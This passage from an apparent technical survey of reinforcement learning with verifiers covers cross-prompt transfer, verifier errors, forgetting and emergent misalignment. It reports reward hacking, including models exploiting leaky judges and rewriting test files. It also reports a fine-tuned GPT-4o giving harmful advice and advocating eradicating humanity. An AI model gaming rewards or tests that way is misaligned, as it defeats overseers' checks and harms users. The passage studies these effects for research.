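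The network has 101,706 parameters, about 16 times as many as the 6,336 numbers needed to specify a separate distribution for each prompt. Any effect of sharing is therefore unlikely to come from a lack of capacity.

### One accepted wrong answer per prompt

For each prompt, the verifier accepts the correct product and one wrong answer. The experiment varies how many prompts share an accepted wrong answer, from each prompt having its own to all 64 sharing one, such as 97. Li and colleagues define a wrong answer's universality, u, as the fraction of prompts for which the verifier accepts it. The verifier always accepts one of the 99 wrong answers to each prompt, so it makes the same number of errors at every value of u.

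Before reinforcement learning, supervised training gives the accepted wrong answer a probability of 3 to 4% on each prompt. The target probability of the correct answer ranges from about 1% on the hardest prompt to 87% on the easiest.

The main measure is the wrong share, which is the probability of the accepted wrong answer divided by the total probability of both accepted answers, averaged over prompts. It starts at about 0.128. Both accepted answers earn a reward of 1, so tilting preserves their odds relative to each other, and the wrong share should stay at about 0.128 for any β and u. The main runs have no KL penalty, so the tilted optimum is a baseline for them, not the unique target of training.

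### Results with shared parameters

After 400 steps with Adam, the wrong share was 0.025 and the model's final accuracy was 97.4% when each prompt had its own wrong answer. When all prompts had the same wrong answer, the wrong share was 0.160 and the final accuracy was 84.0%.

The wrong share fell at low universality in all ten random seeds, but at u = 1 it rose in only five of the ten, by 0.028 on average. A repeat of the experiment gave a rise of 0.021 at u = 1, with a standard error of 0.028. The evidence that low and high universality differ is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a rise at u = 1. Each doubling of the number of prompts with the same wrong answer raised the final wrong share by about 0.018 (95% interval: 0.009 to 0.030).

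These figures depend on the learning rate. For each seed and condition, Li and colleagues used the lowest rate whose final verifier reward was within 0.001 of the best. The table shows the average change in the wrong share at fixed learning rates, including runs with plain gradient ascent (SGD) and with GRPO on groups of eight sampled answers.

| Method | Learning rate | Change at u = 1/64 | Change at u = 1 |
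|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| Adam | 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| Adam | 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| Adam | 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |
| GRPO | 0.0003 | −0.102 | −0.032 |
| GRPO | 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 |
| SGD | 0.3 | −0.077 | +0.867 |
| SGD | 1 | +0.153 | +0.771 |

In every row, the wrong share ends higher at u = 1 than at u = 1/64, but whether it ends above or below its starting point depends on the step size. With SGD at a rate of 0.3 and u = 1, the model ended up giving the shared wrong answer to every problem. Its accuracy was therefore zero, but this would not have been apparent from the verifier's reward, which was 0.987.

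Universality also mattered more than the number of errors. In a separate set of runs, Li and colleagues varied each eightfold. Universality accounted for 43% of the variance in how far the odds of wrong to correct answers changed, compared with 12% for the number of accepted wrong answers per prompt.

### Results with separate parameters

Li and colleagues first replaced the network with a table of free scores for each prompt, starting from the same probabilities. Universality then had almost no effect, and the change per doubling was below 0.003 at every learning rate.

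The table still departed from the tilted optimum, so such drift can occur without other prompts. The table's wrong share rose by 0.161 at u = 1/64 and by 0.164 at u = 1 with Adam at a learning rate of 0.03, whereas it fell by up to 0.077 with SGD.

With SGD, the table was also still far from finished after 400 steps. A separate copy of the transformer for each prompt is the better control. With these copies, the wrong share rose by 0.002 per doubling, with an interval that includes zero. With the shared network, it rose by 0.021 under matched conditions. The difference of 0.019 (95% interval 0.008 to 0.033) is the clearest measurement of the effect of sharing here.

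The copies also show that sharing causes little of the drop in the wrong share at low universality. Even at u = 1, their wrong share fell by 0.090, nearly as much as the shared network's did at u = 1/64, and they kept an accuracy of 95.9%. The drift toward more likely answers could explain most of the copies' drop. In the supervised targets, the correct answer is more likely than the accepted wrong one on 61 of the 64 prompts. If the more likely answer completely replaced the other on every prompt, the wrong share would end at 3/64, or 0.047.

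Sharing parameters has a clearer effect on the odds of the wrong answer against the correct one. Compared with the separate copies, the shared network lowered these odds by a further factor of about 2.7 at u = 1/64 and raised them by a factor of about 8 at u = 1. The intervals for both factors exclude 1, the value that would mean no effect.

### When a wrong answer gains

Take the earlier case where the kernel links only identical answers, with strength κ(x,x') between prompts x and x', and suppose that every prompt has the same pass rate V. Adding up the pushes on a wrong answer h from all N prompts gives

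d/dt log π(h|x) = (W/N)(S − V)

W = Σ_x' κ(x,x') π(h|x')

S is the fraction of W that comes from prompts where the verifier accepts the wrong answer h, so it is the kernel-weighted share of h's probability on those prompts. The wrong answer gains probability when S exceeds the pass rate.

Suppose that 16 of the 64 prompts accept h, so u = 0.25, and that κ is 1 between every pair of prompts. The table compares a model that gives h mostly on the accepting prompts with one that gives h equally often on every prompt.

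| | Mostly on accepting prompts | Equally everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of h on the 16 accepting prompts | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| Probability of h on the 48 rejecting prompts | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| W | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| S | 0.667 | 0.25 |
| Rate of change of log π(h) when V = 0.5 | +0.0019 | −0.0038 |
| Rate of change of log π(h) when V = 0.8 | −0.0015 | −0.0083 |

Both columns use the same verifier, but at a pass rate of 0.5 the wrong answer gains probability in one column and loses it in the other. Above a pass rate of 0.667, it loses probability in both. If every prompt accepts h, S is 1 and the push never turns negative.

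A wrong answer can gain probability while its share of accepted answers falls, because the correct answer can gain faster. If V is 0.5 and the correct answer has probability 0.47 and gets support only from its own prompt, its log-probability grows at 0.47 × 0.5/64 = 0.0037, faster than the 0.0019 in the table.

A universal wrong answer has an advantage because all the prompts reinforce it together, whereas the correct answers differ and must be learned mostly one by one. In the starting models, the gradients for the universal wrong answer had an average cosine similarity of 0.29 between prompts, compared with 0.03 for correct answers. If the wrong answer has a probability of 3.55% on each of the 64 prompts, it gets a total push of 0.0355 × (1 + 63 × 0.287) = 0.68, in units of its kernel on a single prompt. A correct answer would need a probability of 68% to get the same push from its own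 prompt, assuming its kernel there is equally large.

### Holding the starting model fixed

In the main runs, the supervised stage taught the model whichever wrong answers the verifier would later accept, so changing u also changed the starting model. To separate these effects, Li and colleagues made one starting model per seed and used it in every condition. This model gives the wrong answer h with nearly the same probability on every prompt, and also gives a second wrong answer specific to each prompt. The conditions differ only in which of these wrong answers the verifier accepts.

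The threshold predicts a different pattern for the frozen models, in which h loses probability at any u below 1. With equal kernels, S is close to u, for example 0.25 when a quarter of the prompts accept h, so it is below the pass rate for most of training. In the main runs, S was 0.68 at the same u, because the model gave each wrong answer mainly on prompts where the verifier accepted it.

The results fit this prediction. At all six values of u below 1, the shared network reduced the wrong share more than the table of separate scores did, by an extra 0.049 at u = 1/64 and 0.069 at u = 1/2. At u = 1, the shared network showed no clear change in the wrong share at the standard learning rate and a rise of 0.439 at the next higher one. The wrong share jumps at u = 1 here, whereas it rises gradually with u in the main runs.

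### How much the threshold explains

The assumptions behind the threshold do not hold in these models. Pass rates in the supervised targets range from about 5% to 90%, and kernels and probabilities vary between prompts. The network also uses many of the same parameters for different answers, so training on one answer changes the probabilities of others.

Li and colleagues tested the formula against the exact cross-prompt change in the odds of wrong to correct answers, using the measured probabilities and kernels. It predicted the right direction for 93% of 28 averages over several prompts, but for only 70% of 672 individual measurements. A simpler version that assumes equal probabilities and kernels was right for 53% of the individual measurements, which is close to chance. The part of the change that the formula leaves out was typically about 0.9 times as large as the whole change. The threshold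 therefore describes one real influence among several and is unreliable for predicting the change on any single prompt.

### Adding the KL penalty

Li and colleagues also ran the experiment with a KL penalty. At u = 1/64, raising β to 0.3 changed the average shift in the wrong share from −0.104 to 0.000, the value at the tilted optimum, but accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

The tilted optimum has a similar loss of accuracy. Applying the tilting formula with β = 0.3 to the supervised targets gives an average accuracy of about 82%. This agreement suggests that the shared network can come close to all 64 optima at once when the penalty is strong, although opposite errors on different prompts could cancel in the average. If so, the departures in the main runs come from the process of training without a penalty rather than from limits on what the network can represent. The departure was beneficial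 in this case because the tilted optimum preserves the starting model's mistakes. The penalty tested here, β = 0.3, is far stronger than developers commonly use.

### Two repairs of equal size

To test how this affects verifier repair, Li and colleagues trained a starting model to give two wrong answers on each prompt, a universal one that is the same for every prompt and one specific to that prompt. The unrepaired verifier accepts both. One repair rejects the universal answer and the other rejects all the specific ones, so each removes 64 errors.

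| Policy and learning rate | Advantage in accuracy of removing the universal answer |
|---|---|
| Shared network, 0.001 | 8 points (95% interval: 4 to 13) |
| Shared network, 0.003 | 38 points (22 to 55) |
| Separate scores | 6 points (5 to 8) |

The separate scores show a gap because the starting model gives the two kinds of wrong answer different probabilities. If this effect and the effect of sharing are additive, sharing accounts for 32 of the 38 points at the higher learning rate. At the lower rate it accounts for only 2 points, with an interval from −3 to 7. The large gap is good evidence that sharing can matter, but its size is specific to one learning rate. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 after either repair, so it would not have shown which repair was better.

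### Signs of the same effect in larger models

A similar threshold appears in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used GRPO to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with other language models judging its answers. On some problems these judges accept meaningless strings, such as a lone "{". If the policy produces a string equally often on all problems, S is the fraction of problems on which the judge accepts it, and the string should become more likely only if this fraction exceeds the overall pass rate.

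In one run, a fake system message stayed rare even though a score based on its frequency and acceptance rate had predicted that the policy would exploit it first. The judge accepted the message on 30% of problems, barely more than the policy's overall pass rate of 26%. This fits the idea that a string spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's outputs overall. In six runs a second string rose after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second one more often. That also fits, because the overall pass rate approaches the first string's acceptance rate once that string dominates. Lyu and colleagues did not train a control with separate parameters for each problem, but they measured these takeovers on problems outside the training set, where separate copies of the parameters would not have changed.

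Li and colleagues suggest that universality could explain why earlier studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning amplifies a model's existing mistakes. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models with tests that accept particular wrong programs on particular tasks. In the main model, 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training failed a separate, much larger set of tests, compared with 15.2% in the last quarter. An audit confirmed that just under half of these programs were wrong. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the exploit was to rewrite the test file, which works on every task. About 1.2% of the supervised examples contained an exploit, and after reinforcement learning one 7-billion-parameter model used it in over 96% of its answers.

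The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, and neither experiment measured S. Zhang found a roughly constant share, as the tilted optimum predicts, rather than the sharp drop that Li and colleagues saw at low universality. Khalifa and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B almost never used the exploit after the same preparation, so universality alone does not guarantee that a mistake spreads.

The same mistake is also harder to define in a large model. Li and colleagues define it as one identical string. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained larger models on sums of decimals with a verifier that accepted any answer close enough to the correct one. The accepted wrong answers differed from problem to problem, but within about 50 steps the verifier was accepting nearly all of the model's wrong answers. A tendency to answer approximately can evidently spread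 across problems even when their wrong answers differ.

Two other verifiers in that work accepted any response containing a particular word, so both errors were fully universal. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it to mostly correct arithmetic, and accuracy improved before leveling off. When the word was "python", the model wrote code and made up the output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. So the damage from a universal error depends on what else the model learns with it.

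Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a more general condition that does not require identical wrong answers. For gradient flow without a KL penalty, let g_C, g_H and g_R be the gradients of the log-probabilities of giving a correct answer, an accepted wrong answer and a rejected answer, pooled over all prompts. If q is the wrong share of all accepted answers, it grows exactly when

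⟨g_H − g_C, g_C − g_R⟩ + q ‖g_H − g_C‖² > 0

The first term is positive if making correct answers more likely than rejected ones also favors accepted wrong answers over correct ones. The second term is never negative, and for given gradients it increases with q, so a large wrong share tends to reinforce itself. Because the condition pools all prompts, it can't be used to separate the effects of sharing from those of a change in which prompts the model passes.

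In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) simulate training with learned terms for how rewarding an exploit on one coding problem changes the exploit's probability on others. They fitted the simulator to ten training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict when exploits would make up half of a 4-billion-parameter model's responses. The median prediction was off by 11.3% on average. A simulator with cross-prompt terms can therefore forecast real training runs, though this does not prove that the terms are necessary.

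## Prompts that training never visits: transfer and forgetting

In the multiplication experiment, every prompt had its own reward and its own tilted optimum. An untrained prompt has neither, but for a simple policy we can calculate what happens there. Training tilts the policy at the untrained prompt by the rewards of other prompts. This differs from three other possible predictions, which are that the policy would not change, that it would be tilted by the reward the developer would have given there, and that nothing could be predicted.

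### Borrowed rewards

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a policy that first chooses a strategy z, such as algebra or exhaustive search, and then writes an answer. Each prompt x has a fixed feature vector φ(x), and each strategy has a trainable weight vector θ_z. The strategy's score at a prompt is the inner product ⟨θ_z, φ(x)⟩, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

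Training on a prompt x_i adds a multiple of φ(x_i) to each weight vector. How much of this reaches an untrained prompt x' depends on the overlap

c(x',x_i) = ⟨φ(x'), φ(x_i)⟩ / ‖φ(x_i)‖²

which plays the part of the tangent kernel here. If the feature vectors of the training prompts are orthogonal, the change in a score at x' is the sum of the changes at the training prompts, each multiplied by its overlap. Exponentiating the scores gives the theorem:

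π_t(z|x') ∝ π_0(z|x') × Π_i [π_t(z|x_i) / π_0(z|x_i)]^c(x',x_i)

where π_0 is the policy before training and π_t the policy at time t. The formula holds throughout training and not only at the end.

Suppose there is one training prompt with two strategies, *a* and *b*, and training raises the probability of *a* from 0.5 to 0.9, so its odds rise from 1 to 9. At an untrained prompt where *a* starts with probability 0.2, training multiplies its odds of 0.25 by 9 to the power of the overlap.

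| Overlap | Factor for the odds | New odds of a | New probability of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| −0.5 | 1/3 | 0.083 | 0.08 |

With a KL penalty, each training prompt converges to its own tilted optimum, so the ratio at x_i is proportional to exp(r(x_i,z)/β). Here r(x_i,z) is the probability that strategy z leads to an accepted answer at the end of training, or zero if the strategy is invalid for that prompt. Substituting this ratio gives

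π(z|x') ∝ π_0(z|x') exp(r̃(x',z)/β)

r̃(x',z) = Σ_i c(x',x_i) r(x_i,z)

This is the formula for a tilted optimum with r̃, the borrowed reward, in place of the prompt's own reward. "No change" is the special case in which every overlap is zero, and the would-be tilt is the one in which the borrowed rewards match the developer's, apart from a constant. If the verifier would have accepted only b at the untrained prompt, the would-be tilt would lower the probability of a from 0.2 to 0.03, but training with an overlap of 1 raises it to 0.69.

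Tilting never lowers the pass rate on a trained prompt, but borrowed rewards can lower it almost to zero on an untrained one, even when overlaps differ only slightly. Suppose an untrained prompt x' has an overlap of 0.6 with a prompt that rewards only a, and 0.5 with a prompt that rewards only b. The odds of a to b at x' are multiplied by exp(0.1/β), which is 12 at β = 0.04 and about 10⁴³ at β = 0.001. If only b works at x', the model almost never solves it at the smaller β. As β goes to zero, all the probability moves to the strategies with the largest borrowed reward, which keep their original proportions.

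A borrowed reward can also be larger than any reward a verifier could give at the prompt itself. Suppose four training prompts have orthogonal feature vectors of length 1, and an untrained prompt's vector is half their sum, so it also has length 1. Its overlap with each of the four is 0.5, so a strategy that works on all four gets a borrowed reward of 2, while a verifier at the untrained prompt could give at most 1. With β = 0.5, and no borrowed reward for the other strategies, a strategy with probability 0.01 rises to 0.36. A verifier's reward of 1 in place of the borrowed reward would have raised it to 0.07.

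### How much the orthogonality assumption matters

Tomihari's measurements showed that the feature vectors of real prompts are far from orthogonal. Cheng and colleagues assume orthogonality for clarity and note that linear independence is enough, but large training sets don't meet even that weaker condition. Their experiments use 48,000 problems, and the feature vectors can't all be linearly independent because they have only a few thousand entries in models of the size they use.

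The product formula holds in a weaker form. Training still changes each θ_z only along the features of the training prompts, so the change at x' is a weighted sum of the changes at those prompts. But the weights are no longer simple overlaps, and a training prompt can have a negative weight even if its features partly align with those of x'. The borrowed-reward version is weakened further, because with dependent features the training prompts may not all be able to reach their own optima.

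The theorem also requires features that can separate correct from incorrect answers on every training prompt. Predicting the pass rate at x' requires the further assumption that training doesn't change how the model executes each strategy there. Finally, the theorem keeps the features fixed throughout training, but most of what Tomihari's model learned seems to have required changing them. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining how transfer can work than for calculating it in a language model.

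### From mathematics to other tasks

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same mathematics problems, using GRPO for 200 steps. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. The table gives some of the results.

| Benchmark | Qwen before → after | Gemma before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
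| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling other software) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

The theorem allows for this, since both the starting probabilities and the overlaps differ between models. But Cheng and colleagues did not measure the overlaps, and without them the theorem is consistent with almost any pattern of gains and losses. Gemma had also already been instruction-tuned, while Qwen had not, so some of Qwen's gains may come from learning to answer in the expected form.

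One of Qwen's failures on ToolUse shows a habit carrying over from mathematics problems, where writing extra text does no harm if the final answer is right. Before training, the model made a single correct call to a tool that looks up facts about axolotls. Afterwards it made the same call, then asked for the tool's output, simulated more of the conversation and repeated the call, which made the response incorrect.

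Transfer can also help. *REASONING GYM* (2025) introduces a collection of automatically graded tasks. It reports that training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic tasks improved its results by 13.3% on cognition tasks and 9.1% on graph problems, although neither was in the training data.

Coverage can change on a task that the model was not trained on. One example is BoxNet, a planning task from the same collection, which requires moving colored boxes to their targets in a permitted order. After mathematics training, Qwen's pass@1 on 100 BoxNet problems rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and its pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%. Gemma's pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%, but its pass@1024 rose from 16% to 30%. Gemma gained 1,011 correct responses on 14 newly solved problems and lost 2,819 on the 16 it could already solve.

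Smaller changes in coverage are less reliable. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the number Qwen solved fell from 27 to 25 out of 30 in one mathematics competition and rose from 23 to 25 in the next year's. Three of the four problems that switched between solved and unsolved did so because of one to three correct responses.

### Routes missing from 16 samples

Cheng and colleagues also compared how Qwen solved problems before and after training. For each of 240 questions, they drew 16 responses from each version and had a language model group them by main method, ignoring differences in notation and arithmetic. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question.

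The base model may still have given those routes nonzero probability. A route with 5% probability is missing from 16 samples 44% of the time, and even one with 17% probability is missing 5% of the time. A second batch of 16 responses from the unchanged base model would therefore also contain some routes missing from the first.

The sampling method also hides rare routes. Cheng and colleagues drew these responses with top-p sampling at 0.95, which discards the least likely tokens at each step. The softmax gives every token a positive probability, so the model may still be able to produce a response that top-p sampling excludes. Training sampled from the full distribution, so such a response could appear there and earn a reward.

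For some questions the change is too large to be due to chance. On one programming question, all 16 base-model responses compared positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used binary search. If the base model used binary search 5% of the time, training raised the odds of binary search by a factor of about 42. At β = 0.04, a borrowed reward only 0.15 higher for binary search than for direct comparison would produce that increase.

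The same holds for more extreme cases. Gemma solved one BoxNet problem in none of 1,024 attempts before training and in 749 of 1,024 afterwards. Its success rate before training could still have been as high as about 0.29% (a one-sided 95% bound). Starting from that rate, the odds of success must rise more than 900-fold, which requires a borrowed reward of about 0.27 at β = 0.04. The starting rate may have been much lower, but the result can be explained without assuming that the solution was impossible before training.

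Parameter sharing can help most on prompts where the model almost never samples the rewarded response, because the prompt's own reward would then have almost no effect. If the same strategy is common on other prompts, training can reinforce it on those prompts and make it common on this one too.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, tracked a process of this kind in a small transformer that solved puzzles by rewriting strings of symbols. Before reinforcement learning, the model had learned only single rewriting steps, and on the harder puzzles even the shortest solution using those steps exceeded the length limit. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 puzzles at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning on only the three easier levels, it could often solve the hardest puzzles within 16 attempts.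 It had begun to merge several steps into valid shortcuts, and by the end of training most of the merged sequences it used were ones it had found earlier.

In a second experiment, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to simplify Boolean circuits. The shortcuts it learned also worked with new variables and on a type of circuit that had never required them in training. No training prompt was as difficult as the hardest puzzles, so the improvement on those puzzles must have come through shared weights.

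### Predicting forgetting from the trained task

Forgetting means losing skills that a model had before training. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that we can predict forgetting well from how the model has changed on the new task, without measuring how it has changed on the old ones.

"RL's Razor" trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting. The best predictor of forgetting across methods and settings was KL(π_0 ‖ π), averaged over prompts from the new task. A quadratic function of it explained 71% of the variance in forgetting.

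Shenfeld and colleagues used a small image classifier to compare predictors more carefully. They first trained it on digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell odd digits from even ones. Any digit label of the right parity counted as correct, so many different distributions solved the task.

| Predictor of forgetting on clothing | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| KL(π_0 ‖ π) on the new task | 96% |
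| KL(π ‖ π_0) on the new task | 93% |
| Change in hidden activations | 52–55% |
| Change in weights | 34–58% |

They also trained the classifier on labels chosen to solve the task with the smallest possible KL from the starting model. This supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning's advantage seems to come from the solution it reaches rather than the algorithm itself.

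If each prompt had its own parameters, no such relationship could exist, because training would never change the parameters for the old tasks. The product formula may explain why one exists in a shared network. For given overlaps, larger log-odds changes on the training prompts increase both KL and the changes on other prompts. But KL doesn't measure the overlaps or whether the strategies that gain probability are useful on the old tasks. The relationship can therefore hold on average over many benchmarks and still fail for a particular one. Shenfeld and colleagues say that the mechanism is unknown.

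Later results are mixed. *GFT* (2026) reports the same ordering for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with the largest KL and the most forgetting after supervised fine-tuning. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found that reinforcement learning preserved more old skills than supervised fine-tuning despite a larger KL from the base model. They measured KL on the old tasks, so their result does not contradict a rule about KL on the new task. It shows that a model's answers can change considerably on untrained prompts without a matching loss of skill. They tested only one 3-billion-parameter model, and they started reinforcement learning from the supervised model.

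### Why reinforcement learning tends to stay closer

Shenfeld and colleagues offer a proof that policy gradient reaches the fully rewarded policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π_0). The proof treats training as repeatedly discarding rejected responses and refitting the policy to the rest. It assumes that the fits are exact or that their errors add up to a finite total. Ordinary small gradient steps don't meet this condition, because they also favor the more likely of two accepted responses.

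In the worked example with three responses, policy gradient reaches a 99% pass rate with a KL(π ‖ π_0) of 1.35. The policy closest to π_0 with that pass rate, which keeps the original odds between B and C, has a KL of 1.14. Imitating a teacher who always answers C would raise the KL to 2.30. Policy gradient therefore does not reach the minimum KL, but it stays much closer to π_0 than imitating a teacher with unusual preferences would.

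Teachers' preferences can do harm even when every demonstration is correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies a linear softmax policy in which each correct answer has several wordings, such as "4" and "four". Two tasks use different prompts but the same rule for which answer is correct. The policy starts with a perfect score on the first task and no preference between wordings, then trains on the second task.

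With exact gradients, reinforcement learning rewards all wordings of the correct answer equally, so it creates no preference among them and keeps a perfect score on both tasks. In supervised training, the model learns the teacher's preferred wordings. If the teacher's preference among wordings is stronger for one answer than for the other, and the new prompts are off-center on average, this preference also affects which answer the model chooses and causes errors on the first task.

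The guarantee for reinforcement learning depends on the symmetrical start. A real model already prefers some wordings, and the drift toward likelier responses would strengthen those preferences. The two tasks also never disagree about which answer is correct, so training on the rewards from one task favors correct answers on the other.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan likewise find little forgetting from reinforcement learning in a model with one old and one new behavior. Training disturbs the old behavior only where the two overlap, and this effect shrinks exponentially as the behaviors move apart. However, their target explicitly includes the old behavior, and no reward or penalty guarantees that inclusion for prompts outside the training set.

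### The same questions under another label

Transfer can fail even between identical questions with different labels. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built models to show this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach Gemma 3 1B two personas, each of which begins its response with its name. Alice answers multiple-choice questions labeled "Distribution: A" and refuses those labeled "Distribution: B". Bob does the reverse. After this fine-tuning, the model responded as each persona about half the time.

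They then applied reinforcement learning only to questions with label A, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on the same questions with label B fell from 40% to 0%. Training on label B had the opposite effect. In a 27-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 46% to 92% on the trained label and fell from 44% to 0% on the other.

The model's choice of Alice spread from label A, the format it was trained on, to label B, where Alice refuses. If the change had been confined to label A, accuracy on label B would have stayed at 40%.

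In another version that makes this easier to see, Barzdukas and colleagues replaced the names with languages. One persona reasons in English and answers under label A, and the other reasons in Chinese and answers under label B. They trained only on label B, with a KL penalty of β = 0.04 and no reward for the language itself.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese reasoning, label B (trained) | 42% | 97% |
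| Chinese reasoning, label A (untrained) | 40% | 95% |
| Correct answers, label B | 38% | 87% |
| Correct answers, label A | 55% | 11% |

These models also show that a policy can stay close to the reference on the training prompts and still lose correct answers on other prompts. With label A, always choosing Alice instead of choosing her half the time adds only log 2, about 0.69, to KL(π ‖ π_0). This is the smallest change in the choice of persona that earns the full reward, because Bob always refuses under label A. But it removes every correct answer under label B.

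The construction is artificial because it ties behavior to explicit labels and personas. It proves such failures are possible, but gives little evidence of how often ordinary training produces them.

### What decides how far a change spreads

The language experiment gives a rough estimate of the overlap, if we treat all prompts with the same label as one prompt. The log-odds of Chinese reasoning rose by 3.80 under the trained label and by 3.35 under the other, a ratio of 0.88. The model could tell the labels apart, since each persona answered under one and refused under the other, but it chose between the personas in nearly the same way under both.

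So a trained choice can transfer between two kinds of prompt even when the model can distinguish them. To prevent this, the features that drive that particular choice must differ between the prompts. Rewards on label B alone don't train the model to make its choice of language depend on the label, because reasoning in Chinese everywhere earns the same reward as reasoning in Chinese only on label B prompts. Whether the choice transfers then depends on the overlap left by earlier training. Even different subjects may not separate the prompts. When Barzdukas and colleagues dropped the labels and used science questions and reading comprehension as the two groups, training on reading comprehension reduced accuracy on the science questions from 36.5% to zero.

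Choices that make sense on almost any prompt, such as a persona, a language or a general method, are therefore the most likely to spread. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model harmful on unrelated prompts, may be another example. A response that suits only one prompt transfers less. In the multiplication experiment, each correct product was a response of this kind, but the universal wrong answer was not.

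Other training prompts can strengthen or cancel a change, because borrowed rewards can be positive or negative and they add together. If the borrowed rewards for two strategies are equal at a prompt, the odds between them don't change there, as in the earlier example with one shared logit.

A change can spread to untrained prompts without improving the answers to them. Barzdukas and colleagues also trained a model with three personas, which answer questions labeled up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refuse later ones. Reinforcement learning on 2025 questions made the second persona dominant, and further training on 2026 questions made the third dominant. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero because all three personas refuse them, so changing the proportions between personas could not help.

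## Narrow supervised fine-tuning with broad effects

Barzdukas and colleagues built their personas so that a change would spread between prompts, but Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that a change also spread broadly in a model without such preparation. In *Emergent misalignment* (revised version in *Nature*, January 2026), they applied supervised fine-tuning to OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o, using 6,000 examples of insecure code. In these examples, a user asks for ordinary programming help and receives code with a security flaw that the answer doesn't mention.

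The trained model then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity.

The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions, but 6% of the time on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues picked the eight afterwards because they brought out interesting behavior. The 6% is therefore the better estimate of how often the model gives misaligned answers to questions nobody selected for their results.

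### The same code, requested for teaching

In one control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the request so that the user asked for flawed code for an educational purpose. This largely removed the effect.

The control training set contains the same code as the original, so the flawed code alone can't explain the broad effects, and neither can the amount of training or a general drift toward programming. The effect on the model's responses to other prompts depends on the request that the code answers.

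The tangent kernel allows for this because it compares prompt-response pairs, not just responses. But the teaching examples may also produce smaller updates, since a model probably expects insecure code more when the user has asked for it. The control doesn't distinguish smaller updates from updates in a different direction.

### An argument in three steps

The result suggests an argument against the per-prompt picture:

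1. If training conditions the model separately at each prompt, untrained prompts keep the answers they had before.
2. After training on insecure code, the model answered untrained prompts differently.
3. Therefore, training does not condition the model separately at each prompt.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who disagrees must reject a premise or argue that a conclusion about supervised fine-tuning doesn't apply to reinforcement learning.

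The first premise is true of a policy with separate parameters for each prompt, whether it learns from examples or from rewards. It is not true of the formula for the tilted optimum, which applies only to prompts in the training objective. Someone who uses the formula only for those prompts can accept everything Betley and colleagues found, but the argument does refute the stronger hypothesis of "no change".

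This result is weaker evidence against the hypothesis that answers to untrained prompts move to the target the developer would have set there. For supervised fine-tuning, that target is the answers the developer would have demonstrated. If those were ordinary helpful answers, the hypothesis fails. But one could also infer from the code that its author is careless or malicious, and so expect the same author to give harmful answers elsewhere. That reading needs a latent cause shared across prompts, which the per-prompt formula doesn't contain.

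Taken literally, the conclusion was certain before the experiment, since GPT-4o uses the same weights for every prompt. The experiment is informative because the effects spread to such distant subjects and the content was so harmful. How much we can learn from it therefore depends on how well supported the second premise is.

### A repeat with GPT-4o

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and compared it with a copy trained on secure code. Higher scores are better in all four tests below.

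| Test | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| Schreiber and Goldstein's alignment benchmark | 91.8% | 90.4% | 77.0% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

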